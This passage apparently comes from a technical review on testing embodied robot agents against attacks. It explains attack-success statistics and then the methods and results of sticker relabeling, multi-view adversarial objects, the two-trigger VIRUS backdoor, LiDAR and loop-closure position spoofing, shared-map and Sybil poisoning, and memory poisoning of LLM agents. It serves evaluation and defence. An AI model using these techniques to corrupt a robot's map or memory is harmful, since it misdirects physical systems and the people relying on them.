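| Succeeds clean | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Fails clean | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

SR falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 percentage points. ASR is 41.7% (50/120) if it means the share of clean successes that fail under attack, 25% (50/200) if those same failures are divided by all tasks, and 60% if it counts every failure under attack. All four numbers are correct, so a report should print the whole table and let readers calculate the one they need.

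The attack is unlikely to have helped with the ten tasks that succeed only under attack, so at least some outcomes probably changed by chance. Chance can also turn a success into a failure. To find out how often, the assessor runs the 200 tasks clean a second time. Suppose 120 succeed again, but only 102 of them are among the original 120. SR is unchanged, but 18 of the original 120 successes have failed, which gives an "ASR" of 15% with no attack. The attack produced 32 more failures than the rerun, and this difference of 26.7 percentage points is a better estimate of its effect than 41.7%.

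Part of the 15% comes from how the assessor chose the tasks. The agent succeeded at some of the original 120 by luck and may not succeed at them again, whether or not it is attacked. The fair comparison for the attacked runs is therefore the clean rerun.

Capable agents vary this much too. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, ran 100 R2R-CE tasks six times without any attack, three times at each of two reasoning settings. The agent succeeded every time on 62 tasks, failed every time on 8, and had mixed results on the other 30. It completed 81 tasks in one run at the higher setting, so 19 of those (23%) failed in at least one of the other five runs. Some of that variation may come from the change of setting, but a single clean run would not have shown any of it.

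An agent's score can vary between runs even with the model's random sampling turned off. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software-writing agents and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The variation remained at temperature 0, which should make a model choose the same words each time, because small numerical differences in the computation still changed the output. Runs often diverged early and then followed different strategies. Navigation runs can diverge in the same way, so several clean and attacked runs per task are better than one of each.

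### What 52 successes in 52 trials can support

He and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for the yoga ball, from 52 trials. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval for such a result. With no failures, the upper limit is 1, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the success probability at which 52 successes in a row would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$p_L^{52} = 0.025, \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/52} \approx 0.932$$

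The 95% interval therefore runs from 93.2% to 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends either an exact interval like this one or the similar Wilson interval when a rate is close to 0 or 1, because the usual approximation is unreliable there.

The calculation assumes that the 52 trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained policies, makes its episodes independent by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state for each one. The yoga-ball trials are much more alike. Only 12 use instructions that people wrote, and the other 40 use ChatGPT rewordings with the same meaning. The software leads the agent along the route, so the agent passes the same ball at the same viewpoints however the instruction is worded. Because the backdoor responds to what the camera shows, rewording the instruction does little to test whether the backdoor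 could fail.

If the rewordings added no information, the evidence would be 12 successes in 12 trials, with a lower limit of 73.5%. R2R has three human instructions for each path, so those 12 could cover as few as four routes, and four successes in four trials would have a lower limit of only 39.8%. Neither limit is correct, since the rewordings do add some information, but both show how much the 93.2% lower limit depends on the trials being independent. More sightings of different balls, in different rooms and lighting, would strengthen the result far more than another 40 rewordings.

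Agents that keep their memory need even more care, because jobs that inherit the state left by earlier jobs are not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, says that the analysis must either use the whole run as the statistical unit or otherwise account for the dependence. For VTM-Nav, Xu and colleagues resampled buildings 10,000 times, keeping each building's searches together. On the second version of HM3D, their agent succeeded in 72.0% of 1,000 searches, compared with 70.0% for a control whose memory they reset. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.60 to 3.87 percentage points, so even 1,000 searches did not show whether the memory raised the success rate.

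A small test may miss a real effect. *Physical AI* calculates that each policy needs about 356 independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the clean and attacked agents on the same tasks can reduce that number, but running several trials in the same building can increase it.

### Measuring harm after the attack ends

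An attack success rate (ASR) for one task can't distinguish a robot that recovers as soon as the poster comes down from one that avoids the study for a week. An assessor needs three more measures, all starting when the cause is removed.

**Steps until recovery.** If the poster is removed while the robot is in the bathroom, the assessor saves the robot's full state and starts two copies from there, one with the saved state unchanged and one with the false score corrected. If they need 90 and 60 steps respectively to reach the chair, the false score added 30 steps after the poster was removed. The other 60 include the journey back from the bathroom, which the original detour made necessary. If a copy never reaches the chair, the assessor should record that it had not recovered by the step limit, because leaving such runs out of the average would make the worst attacks look mild.

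**False entries that remain.** *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of software agents that share memory, measures the share of stored false items that are still active after a dormant period. To apply this measure to a map, the assessor first has to decide what counts as false. One way is to replay the same route with and without the poster, compare the two maps, and mark every cell that differs by more than a set amount. The assessor then continues both runs along the same route, with no poster in view, and counts the marked cells that still differ after a fixed number of steps. The assessor should also report how many times the robot observed those cells.

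The count should include copies of the false entry. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, groups later sessions by whether they retrieve only the original poisoned entry, only other entries carrying the same content, or both. Suppose false content reaches the model in 40 later tasks. In 10 it comes from the original entry alone, in 18 from summaries alone, and in 12 from both. Deleting the original would still leave 30 of the 40 tasks exposed.

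**Failures in later tasks.** A false memory entry does harm only if the agent later reads it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 memory-poisoning cases through 24 configurations of software agents. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases but led to the intended harmful result in 50.3%. Counting every stored entry as a completed attack would have overstated the number of completed attacks by about two thirds.

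The assessor can have a robot run one attacked task followed by five ordinary ones, then compare those five with the same tasks run after a clean start. If 20 such sequences produce 30 failures in the 100 later tasks, and the same tasks produce 18 after a clean start, the earlier attack is associated with 12 extra failures. The sample size is 20 sequences, not 100 tasks, because the tasks in a sequence share one memory. If several robots use the same map, a robot that never saw the poster should run some of the later tasks.

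## Testing whether a false observation becomes a lasting map entry

A tester must end an attack to measure the harm that outlasts it. In two detailed studies of corrupted robot maps, the misleading sticker or altered object stayed in place until the robot acted. Both studies give good evidence that a false observation can enter a map and change what the robot does, but neither measures how long the false entry would have lasted once its cause was gone. The *VIRUS* paper claims lasting corruption, but this depends on an update rule that prevents later observations from correcting the map.

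### A sticker that renames an object

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tests a simulated household robot that must find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The tasks come from HomeRobot, a benchmark that runs in Habitat. The first half of each task is an object search much like the search for the chair, and the robot keeps a map throughout.

A detector called DETIC outlines each object in the camera image and gives it an initial label. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, then compares a crop of each object with the name of the goal. If the highest-scoring object scores above 0.28, the software relabels it as the goal, regardless of DETIC's label. The software stores the label in a voxel map, a three-dimensional grid of 5 cm cubes, and both the route planner and the pick-up command read it from there.

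CLIP responds to printed words as well as to appearance, so a sticker with the goal's name on it can score as highly as the goal itself. This is an adversarial attack on recognition, not a prompt injection, because the sticker only names an object and contains no instruction.

Raising the threshold would not help this robot much. Without stickers, the wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right ones between 0.28 and 0.30. Stickers scored in the same range as the right objects, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject the real goal.

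Iranmanesh and Liu compare the voxel map to a cache, a store of earlier results that software reuses instead of recomputing. In cache poisoning, a familiar attack on computer networks, the attacker gets one false result stored and every later reader receives it. The robot's map has the same weakness because CLIP's output is written once, and the planner then reads it at every step without checking whether it is still true.

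The standard HomeRobot agent relies on DETIC alone, which printed words do not fool in this way. Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP step for their experiment to represent the many robots that identify objects by matching images with text. They also produced misclassifications in EmbCLIP, a navigation agent of this kind that others had built. The results therefore apply to a common type of design, and an assessor should first check whether the robot being tested uses it.

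### Forty wrong pickups in 59 tasks

The benchmark has 1,199 tasks, but the robot failed most of them even without an attack. It never found the object in 860, failed to pick it up in 159 and failed to reach the destination in 121. Iranmanesh and Liu kept the 10 tasks it completed and the 49 in which it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. In each of these 59 tasks, they added one sticker to a surface along the expected route, closer to the start than the real object was.

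The robot picked up something other than the goal in 40 of the 59 tasks, an attack success rate (ASR) of 67.8%. The rate was similar in the tasks it had completed without the attack (7 of 10) and in those where it had failed only at the end (33 of 49). It carried the wrong object to the destination in all 40 tasks, but in the 33 it then failed to put the object down, as it had without the attack.

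Iranmanesh and Liu treat 67.8% as an exact figure because they tested every eligible task, which is fair for those 59 tasks. For a prediction about other homes, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 55% to 78%, and even this assumes that the tasks are independent and typical. They are probably not typical, since the unattacked robot completed fewer than 1% of the full set. The robot's distance and viewing angle varied, but Iranmanesh and Liu chose each sticker's position for visibility. A visitor who placed stickers without knowing where the robot would start might succeed less often.

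In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of the sticker. The sticker had appeared in the background of the knife's cropped picture, and CLIP scored the whole crop. A false label can therefore end up on an object the attacker never touched, so a tester should compare the map for some distance around the cue.

In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the robot behaved exactly as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the viewing angle, an obstruction or the crop kept the sticker's score below the threshold. If so, the attack failed only when the false label never entered the map, and the robot picked up the wrong object in all 40 tasks where the label did enter.

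In several of these failed tasks, the robot stored the false label early, explored for several more seconds, and then returned to pick up the sticker. In all 40 cases, the pick-up command used the stored label and position, and CLIP did not check the object again.

This is weaker evidence of lasting harm than it seems, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked it up, and a new check may well have given the same wrong answer. The experiment also doesn't show what would have happened if someone had removed the sticker while the robot was exploring. The robot might have gone back to an empty table, or it might have corrected the label the next time it looked.

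### An object that looks wrong from many viewpoints

A sticker may fool the robot from one position but not from the next. *WildOS* (2026), which describes an outdoor object-search robot, reports that combining evidence from several viewpoints removes many of these temporary errors. The main remaining failure is when the model misclassifies the same object from many viewpoints. Xie and colleagues designed their AdvOF attack to cause this failure.

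The attack has three stages. The first finds the chosen object in many images and combines these views into one three-dimensional object, so that a change to its surface appears in the right place from every side. The second changes the surface until the vision-language model (VLM) matches the object with the attacker's label, while keeping the colour and shape close to the original and trying not to affect how the model interprets the surroundings. The third merges the changes that suit different viewpoints, giving more weight to close and complete views and rejecting changes that spoil the effect from a viewpoint already handled.

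This kind of attack would be easy to miss in a general check of the map. The object looks roughly normal to a person, and the objects around it keep their correct labels. In a map of 50 objects, mislabeling one lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points, even though every search for that object may fail.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, the model recognised a chair with a confidence of 0.44. After the AdvOF attack, it took the chair for a table with a confidence of 0.81. They also tried two attacks designed for flat images. One lowered the confidence in "chair" only to 0.41. The other lowered it to 0.13 but did not carry over to viewpoints it had not been prepared for. When they photographed each altered object from 20 new viewpoints in simulation, AdvOF misled the model more consistently than these two attacks or two earlier three-dimensional ones.

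The AdvOF study tested four agents: VLMaps; CLIP-Fields, which stores image features in a learned model of the scene; CoW, which searches unfamiliar places for a named object; and ORION, which talks with a user while it looks for that user's belongings. Each agent was tested on 2,000 combinations, made up of 20 scenes, 10 objects per scene and 10 instructions per object. AdvOF impaired navigation in all four agents when the attacker had access to the agent's VLM, and did little harm in environments without the altered object. The ASR in this study counts wrong labels, not failed journeys, so it can't be compared with the 67.8% for the sticker.

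The harm also depended on the altered object's position in the sequence of goals. If it was the first of several, the agent also did much worse on the later ones, because the mistake had taken it to a different area where those goals were less likely to be. If it was the last, the agent did worse only on that goal. A test that always corrupts the final goal will therefore underestimate the damage.

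How much an attacker needs to know about the agent depends on what changes after the attack is prepared. When Xie and colleagues switched to a different image encoder within the same model family, the largest loss of performance was 25.0%. When they moved the same objects to a different set of scenes, it was 7.9%. An agent with a different VLM was much harder to fool, and the attack did only about as well as earlier methods had done with full access to their target. Not knowing which VLM the agent uses therefore puts an attacker at a real disadvantage but does not rule out an attack.

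Xie and colleagues also sheared, rescaled, brightened and darkened the images and added noise to them, to roughly approximate the variation in real camera images. The attack still worked after all of these changes, though shearing and noise weakened it most. But the altered objects existed only in images. For each test, the researchers replaced the object's pictures with altered ones and rebuilt the semantic map from the result.

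The map therefore never held the correct label, and the agent never saw the object unaltered afterwards. This case is realistic for an agent like VLMaps, which builds its map before navigating, if the altered object was in the building during mapping. It doesn't show whether the map would recover after someone removed the object.

In a map that keeps a plain average, the remaining error depends on how many false views were added. If every view contributes the same number of pixels, one false view still makes up 1/11 of the average (about 9%) after ten correct views, while ten false views make up 50%. An object that fools the robot from every side can therefore leave a much larger error in the map than a sticker that works from one angle, even if both are removed at the same time.

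### An update that later observations cannot undo

*VIRUS* focuses on the step that writes observations into the state rather than on the objects in the building. Its published abstract outlines an attack on zero-shot object navigation (ZSON) agents but omits numerical success rates and the access the attacker needs.

The attack activates only when two triggers are present. Its full name, Visual-Instruction Recurrent Update Subversion, suggests that the robot must see one and receive the other in its instruction, though the abstract defines neither. A pair of triggers is harder to find than a single one. If an assessor shows the robot a suspicious vase during ordinary requests, and separately tries a suspicious phrase in an empty hall, both tests may miss the attack. Each pair of cues therefore needs four runs: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone, and one with both.

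Once active, the attack creates a false potential field. In robotics, a potential field gives every spot on the floor a number, and the robot moves towards lower numbers as a ball rolls downhill. The goal has the lowest number. In the simplest version, the number is just the remaining distance. An attacker can trap the robot by adding a false dip along the way:

| Distance along the hall | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m (goal) |
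|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True field | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Field with a false dip | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the true field, the robot drives straight to the goal. With the false dip, it reaches the 3 m mark and finds a higher number on either side, so it stays there, although nothing blocks the hall. These numbers are only an illustration, and a planner that looks further ahead would not get stuck in such a small dip. The abstract describes the false field as geometrically consistent, which presumably means that it fits the floor the robot can drive on, and as "velocity-modulated", so its strength or shape may depend on the robot's speed.

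In most agents, later observations would gradually remove the dip. *VIRUS* blocks this correction with what the abstract calls an irreversible update operator. Plain overwriting is also irreversible in that the old value can't be recovered from the new one, but it lets the next accurate observation correct an error at once. The simplest rule that blocks correction would lock every affected location from the moment the triggers appear, though the actual operator may be more elaborate.

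The main uncertainty is who could carry out such an attack. According to the abstract, the weakness is that agents accept a VLM's output without checking whether the observation is authentic. That fits an attacker who controls only what the robot sees and what people ask it to do. But such an attacker, for example someone who hangs a poster in the hall, normally cannot replace the agent's update operator. Either somebody has changed the agent's software, or the attack exploits an existing rule that ignores corrections, such as one that always keeps the highest score. In an agent that stores its state as text, a false entry might also lead the model to discount later observations. The first case requires access to the software, while the others might require only a visit to the building or control of a request.

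The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether "backdoor" is the right word for *VIRUS*. He et al. planted their backdoor in the weights of a navigation policy during training. *VIRUS* is "training-free", so any hidden behaviour must be outside those weights. If an attacker has installed the operator in the agent's code, where it does nothing until both triggers appear, "backdoor" is a reasonable term. Inspecting the policy would not find this backdoor, and retraining the policy would not remove it. If the attacker only supplies inputs that exploit the existing rule, the attack is closer to memory poisoning that requires two cues.

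The abstract also reports that the attack gets past defences that rely on safety-aligned large models. This would not be surprising, because developers train such models mainly to refuse harmful requests, and a wrong number on a floor map doesn't look like one.

### Where each attack acts

| | Sticker (Iranmanesh and Liu) | Altered object (Xie and colleagues) | *VIRUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The label of one detected object | The stored map, through consistent false evidence from many views | The rule that updates the state |
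| What the attacker needs | A brief visit and the name of a likely goal | Images of the building, a way to alter an object and, for the best results, the agent's VLM | Two triggers and possibly access to the software |
| Evidence after the cause has gone | None, as the sticker stayed in view | None, as the map contained only altered views | A claim of permanent corruption, without published figures in the abstract |
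| What would probably correct the map | A new look at the place without the sticker | Enough honest views, or a rebuilt map | The original update rule, plus a repair of the stored state |

Where an attack acts largely determines which improvements would help against it. An object detector that ignores printed words would defeat the sticker but not a corrupted update rule. A map that requires consistent detections from several viewpoints would stop many stickers, but AdvOF is designed to produce that consistency. Reinstalling the software would not be enough against *VIRUS* if the robot then loaded the previous day's map.

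An assessor needs to know separately whether the false label enters the map, whether it stays there, and whether the robot acts on it, because a single overall success rate does not distinguish these outcomes.

### Introducing a false cue and taking it away

Without a real attack, the tester can make the detector in a simulation return a wrong label for one object over a fixed number of frames and then let it work normally again. This measures the memory on its own. A second round with a physical cue, such as a plain printed card, shows whether an ordinary input can get the same false label into the map. If the card fails, the memory may still be fragile, and a stronger attack might succeed.

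In the flat, say the chair is in the study and a cardboard box stands in the bathroom, where the robot can see it from the hall. The cue is a card on the box that carries the name of the target. The procedure is then:

1. Run the search several times without the card, saving the robot's full state at every step.
2. Put the card on the box and let the robot see it a set number of times. Repeat the test with one view and with ten, because exposure affects how much remains.
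3. Take the card away while the robot is facing elsewhere, but leave the box.
4. Drive the robot along a fixed route that gives it honest views of the box from different distances and angles. Save the state after 0, 1, 5 and 20 of them.
5. From each saved state, start a copy of the robot that chooses its own route, and record where it goes and which stored entry its planner used.
6. Repeat everything with a blank card, and again with the printed card left in place.

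The box has to stay because removing it would also change the depth image. The software might then delete the object for purely geometric reasons, and the tester would not learn whether the robot could correct a label. The fixed route guarantees the accurate views, since a robot that chose its own route might avoid the bathroom because of the false entry.

Runs with the blank card show how often a new object in the bathroom distracts the robot without any false label. Iranmanesh and Liu compared runs with the sticker against runs with none. This showed that the sticker changed the robot's behaviour, but a blank sticker would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of an extra object. Runs with the card left in place show how much harm the attack does while it continues, which gives the tester a comparison for the harm that remains after the card is removed.

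Suppose the tester makes 30 runs with the printed card. When the card comes down, the map contains the false label in 24 of them. After five honest views the label remains in 15, and in 9 of those 15 the robot drives to the box and stops there. The share of runs that end in a lasting failure is

$$\frac{24}{30} \times \frac{15}{24} \times \frac{9}{15} = \frac{9}{30} = 30\%$$

The first fraction is the chance that the false label enters the map (80% here), the second is the chance that it then survives five honest views (62.5%), and the third is the chance that a surviving label misleads the robot (60%). If a developer improves the detector, the first fraction should fall. If the second stays high after many honest views, the developer needs to examine the update rule. In the sticker study, the first fraction is 40/59 and the third is 40/40, based on Iranmanesh and Liu's account of their failed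 attacks, but the second can't be calculated because the sticker stayed in place throughout.

If the robot drives to the box even though the map is correct again, the false label probably reached another store, such as the current target or the text history, before the map recovered. These runs belong in a separate count. Adding them to the 9 would suggest the map caused the failure, and leaving them out would make the agent look safer than it is.

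For maps that store numbers in place of labels, the tester can measure what remains as a fraction. Let $v_k$ be the value after $k$ honest views in a run with the card, $c_k$ the value at the same point in a clean run along the same route, and $k = 0$ the moment of removal:

$$R_k = \frac{|v_k - c_k|}{|v_0 - c_0|}$$

If the false reading raised a cell to 0.9 and five honest views then lowered it to 0.34, while the clean run stayed at 0.2 throughout, $R_5$ is 0.14/0.7, or 20%. Two clean runs may also differ slightly, so the tester should measure that difference before treating a small remainder, such as 5%, as damage. If the card did not change the cell, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction has no useful meaning.

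### When the honest views are unreliable

On a real robot, a correct view of the box doesn't always produce a correct detection. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports experiments on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot in which a VLM checked whether remembered objects were still there. The VLM's miss rate varied substantially with the object and the viewing conditions. In some cases the robot recorded the same series of detections whether the object was present or had been removed.

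A tester therefore cannot rely on the robot's own detections to establish what was in the room, and needs an independent record, such as video from a fixed camera, of when the card went up and came down. Runs with a real chair in the bathroom throughout would also help. If the robot misses the real chair in a third of its views, its failure to see one on the box is weak evidence that the memory has recovered.

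In the same experiments, repeated visits to nearby positions could provide highly redundant evidence. Twenty frames from almost the same spot in the doorway should not count as twenty honest views. The tester might group views by position and report the number of frames and the number of distinct positions, such as 20 frames from four positions. Otherwise, an update rule could appear to resist correction when the robot has actually made the same mistake 20 times.

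The Spot study also shows why step 5 is necessary. Its robot could keep an unsupported memory but stop using it as a direct destination, so that a later sighting could restore it. In all three comparisons, this kept the robot from repeatedly heading for an object that was no longer there. Three comparisons are few, but they show that an entry can stay in memory while losing influence on the route, so a test that only counted false entries would have marked this robot as failing.

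### Checking an update rule that may have hidden triggers

The introduce-and-remove test can miss an attack like *VIRUS*. If the harmful operator stays dormant until two particular triggers appear, the tester's card won't activate it, and the map will recover as designed. Trying every pair of objects and phrases isn't practical.

Replaying recorded runs is a partial solution. During normal use, the robot records its camera and motion data, its instructions, the outputs of its VLM and its state after each update. The assessor feeds the recorded inputs, including the VLM outputs, into a trusted copy of the update code on a separate computer and compares the two series of states. Reusing the recorded VLM outputs avoids false alarms, since the VLM might produce different outputs on a second run. Any difference beyond rounding error means the robot is not running the trusted code or something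 else has changed its state.

The assessor doesn't need to know the triggers for this to work, but the triggers must appear in the recording. The recording must also be reliable, which is hard to ensure because an attacker who can replace the update rule may also be able to alter the recording. Sending each record to a separate machine as soon as the robot produces it would make such tampering harder.

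If the two series match and a false entry still survives many varied and correct detections, the agent's original rule is the cause. An attacker may then be able to cause lasting corruption without any access to the software, so the assessor should repeat the test with cues that an ordinary visitor could bring.

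## Testing the position estimate and the memory kept between tasks

The card test assumes that the software has the robot's correct position when the camera sees the box. If the position is wrong, a robot with a perfect detector and a sound update rule still writes correct observations into the wrong cells. An attacker can therefore corrupt the map by altering the position estimate, without fooling the VLM.

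### How a robot works out where it is

In an unfamiliar building, a robot has to estimate its position while it builds a map, a process called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Wheel sensors, or an inertial measurement unit (IMU) that measures acceleration and rotation, give a first guess of how far the robot has moved. Small errors in this guess add up, so the software compares the latest camera image or laser scan with earlier ones and adjusts the position estimate until they line up.

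The navigation software also looks for places the robot has visited before. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, calls this step loop closure. If the current surroundings resemble part of the map closely enough, the software treats this as a return to that place and uses the match to reduce the accumulated error.

Every observation enters the map through the position estimate. If the estimated position is $\hat{p}$, the estimated heading is $\hat{\theta}$, and the camera sees a feature at $z$ relative to the robot, the software stores the feature at

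$$\hat{x} = \hat{p} + R(\hat{\theta})\,z$$

where $R$ rotates the measurement into the map's frame. The measurement $z$ can be exactly right while the stored location $\hat{x}$ is wrong.

Suppose the robot is 4 m along the hall and sees the kitchen doorway in the side wall, 3 m further on. The doorway is at 7 m, but if the position estimate puts the robot at 6 m, the software stores the doorway at 9 m. An error in heading misplaces distant objects more than near ones. A 10-degree error misplaces a doorway 3 m away by about half a metre, and one 10 m away by about 1.7 m.

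A constant error in the position estimate may do no harm while it lasts. Suppose the robot's estimated position is 6 m and the doorway's stored position is 9 m, both 2 m too high. The planner correctly orders a 3 m drive. If the estimate then recovers to 4 m while the doorway is still stored at 9 m, the planner sends the robot 5 m down the hall, where it faces a wall. An assessor who ends the test when the attack ends could miss this failure.

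### Laser attacks on the position estimate

Much of the evidence on position attacks concerns LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) aimed a laser from up to 50 m away at the LiDAR of a ground vehicle driving outdoors. Their removal attack erased part of each scan, and their injection attack added a wall that wasn't there. The researchers measured how far each of three localization algorithms strayed from the path it estimated without an attack.

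| Algorithm | Error under removal | Error under injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The study's main result, an error of at least 4.2 m on all three algorithms, therefore holds only for the removal attack. The vehicle also relied on LiDAR alone, with no IMU or satellite positioning, and the attacker knew its route.

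The surroundings also mattered, because where buildings stand on every side, the untouched part of the scan can still give a correct match. In simulation, the removal attack caused an average error of 1.1 m with the laser in a random spot and 14.1 m with it in a spot chosen for its weak geometry. A furnished room, with its many corners and edges, might therefore seem fairly safe.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, attack the position estimate with a moving fake wall. The wall's shape pushes the estimate in a consistent direction, and its movement makes errors build up from scan to scan. The team simulated 100 laser positions along each of three outdoor courses and counted an error of 3 m or more as a success. This attack succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary fake wall.

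They then tested the attack indoors on a sensor rig resembling a mobile robot. It succeeded in nearly every run against all three algorithms. Two of them combine LiDAR with an IMU, but the IMU did not protect those two. However, the 100 runs behind each success rate used the same recorded data with different random seeds. These runs show how reliably the algorithms fail on those recordings, and are much weaker evidence than 100 separate drives. The team also calculated the positions from recordings, so the experiment did not show a robot driving off course.

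The same paper proposes a detector, ISD-SLAM, which checks the SLAM estimate against motion sensors that a laser cannot affect:

$$D = w_{ori}E_{ori} + w_{speed}E_{speed}$$

Here $E_{ori}$ and $E_{speed}$ measure disagreement about direction and speed, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. When $D$ passes a threshold, the system discards the SLAM estimate and relies on the motion sensors. Once the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new track to the old one. In simulation, 96% of the system's detections were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the best weights are hard to choose for a course the developer hasn't seen.

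A sudden two-metre jump should stand out in such a check. If an attacker could spread the same error over 200 steps of 0.25 m, each step would be off by only 1 cm, a 4% speed error that might pass as ordinary wheel slip. Even a prompt alarm corrects only the robot's track, so the positions of any objects stored in the wrong place before the alarm would still need correcting.

### What carries over to an indoor robot

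The vehicle results show that position attacks work outside the laboratory, but the distances don't apply directly to a flat. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR doesn't work against a robot that has only a camera and wheel sensors, like the one in the chair search. D-SLAMSpoof also requires the attacker to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, and newer scanners that randomize their pulses may resist it.

Attacks that mislead the matching step are more general, and they have worked against cameras. In a demonstration in *SoK*, added patches and objects made a T-junction match a straight road that the vehicle had seen earlier. The camera-based system ORB-SLAM2 falsely detected a loop closure and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the earlier road. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a similar attack in which a highly textured patch,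 printed or digital, created false loop closures that distorted the whole map. Such mistakes would probably be easier to cause in a hotel with identical corridors. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) found that altered depth images could also be disastrous for SLAM, although this attacker needs access to the sensor data.

Many simulator benchmarks cannot reveal these problems because they give the agent its true position. For example, the two robots in *GoalVLM* (James, Habel and colleagues, 2026) receive their position and heading at every step. An agent can therefore score well even if it cannot notice that its position estimate is wrong.

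An assessor can fill this gap by changing the simulator's reported position while leaving the images unchanged. One run might shift the position by two metres for 50 steps and then restore the true position. A second run should introduce the same error gradually, and a third should rotate the heading. The assessor then compares the stored objects and doorways with those from a clean run along the same route, and sends the robot back to the affected places. The size of the error needs to suit the task, because a robot that stops two metres from a chair fails an object search with a 1 m limit but passes an R2R route with a 3 m limit.

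### Maps shared between robots

When robots share a map, one robot's mistake can misdirect another. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) listed poisoned map merging as an open security problem. The damage depends heavily on the rule used to merge the maps.

GoalVLM keeps the highest value that either robot holds for each cell. Suppose one robot maps the kitchen doorway correctly at 7 m, and the other, with its position two metres off, maps it at 9 m:

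| Place along the wall | Correct map | Shifted map | Merged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | Opening | Wall | Wall |
| 9 m | Wall | Opening | Wall |

Each robot recorded a doorway, but the merged map has none. A planner using that map would treat the kitchen as sealed off. Repeated observations by the accurate robot would not restore the doorway to the merged map; that would require correcting the other robot's map.

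The same rule also spreads false detections between robots. GoalVLM requires two consecutive detections before a robot approaches an object, but both can come from the same robot. Switching off sharing would hurt performance, since James and colleagues found that adding a second robot raised the success rate from 38.6% to 56.2% over 137 searches.

A hostile team member can do more damage than a mistaken one. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of eight drones, one of which invented extra teammates. The fake drones claimed areas to explore and sent false scans. With eight fakes sending random scans, the team left 25% of the space unexplored on average. The figure was 45% in offices, where a few openings lead to many rooms, and 12% in open warehouses.

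The study also shows why testers should measure the map's accuracy as well as how much of the space the drones explore. In one defence, each drone checked the data it received against what it later saw. The drones again explored at least 99.4% of the space, but when the fakes sent plausible scans, between 3,000 and 4,800 false cells remained in each honest drone's map, compared with about 60 for an unattacked team. A tester who looked only at coverage would have called the defence a success, and the next mission might have started with thousands of false cells.

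A stronger defence ignored every teammate whose physical presence no drone had confirmed. It reduced the number of false cells to the normal level in most settings, but 1,386 false cells remained when two compromised drones worked together. Mahesh and colleagues did not test a real drone that sends false reports under its own identity. Checking for physical presence also wouldn't expose an uncompromised robot that has been fooled by a poster, because that robot is where it reports being.

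Comparing maps from several robots may eventually remove a false area, but only after enough robots have visited that area. In *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022), two of eight simulated robots submitted false maps of a small town, and their changes could stay in the merged map until enough other robots submitted maps that disagreed. If only one robot visits a building's basement, a false map of the basement may never be corrected.

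### Memory that returns in a later task

A misplaced doorway can also stay in the robot's memory after the task ends, when the robot may be in a different room working on a different request. *SPARK* (2026), a method for correcting a robot's long-term memory, starts from the observation that missing objects, wrong labels and misplaced geometry carry over into later tasks unless something corrects them.

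For a stored falsehood to cause harm later, three things have to happen. The agent stores it ($S$), retrieves it in a later task ($R$) and acts on it ($A$):

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S)\times P(R\mid S)\times P(A\mid S,R)$$

Each probability after the first applies only to the cases that passed the earlier steps. If the agent stores 80% of hostile entries, retrieves half of those in a given later task and acts on 60% of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of cases.

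The 24% figure is for one later task, but an entry that stays in memory can cause a harmful action in any later task. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in five tasks is $0.8 \times (1 - 0.7^5)$, or 67%, where 0.7 is the probability that a stored entry causes no harmful action in one task. Applying the 24% to each task separately would give 75%, which is too high because the entry has to get into memory only once.

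Published success rates often cover only part of this chain, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded in 76.6% of cases in which the agent retrieved the hostile entry, but in only 35.6% of cases overall.

### Results from software agents

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on software agents. Each attack hides hostile content in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory.

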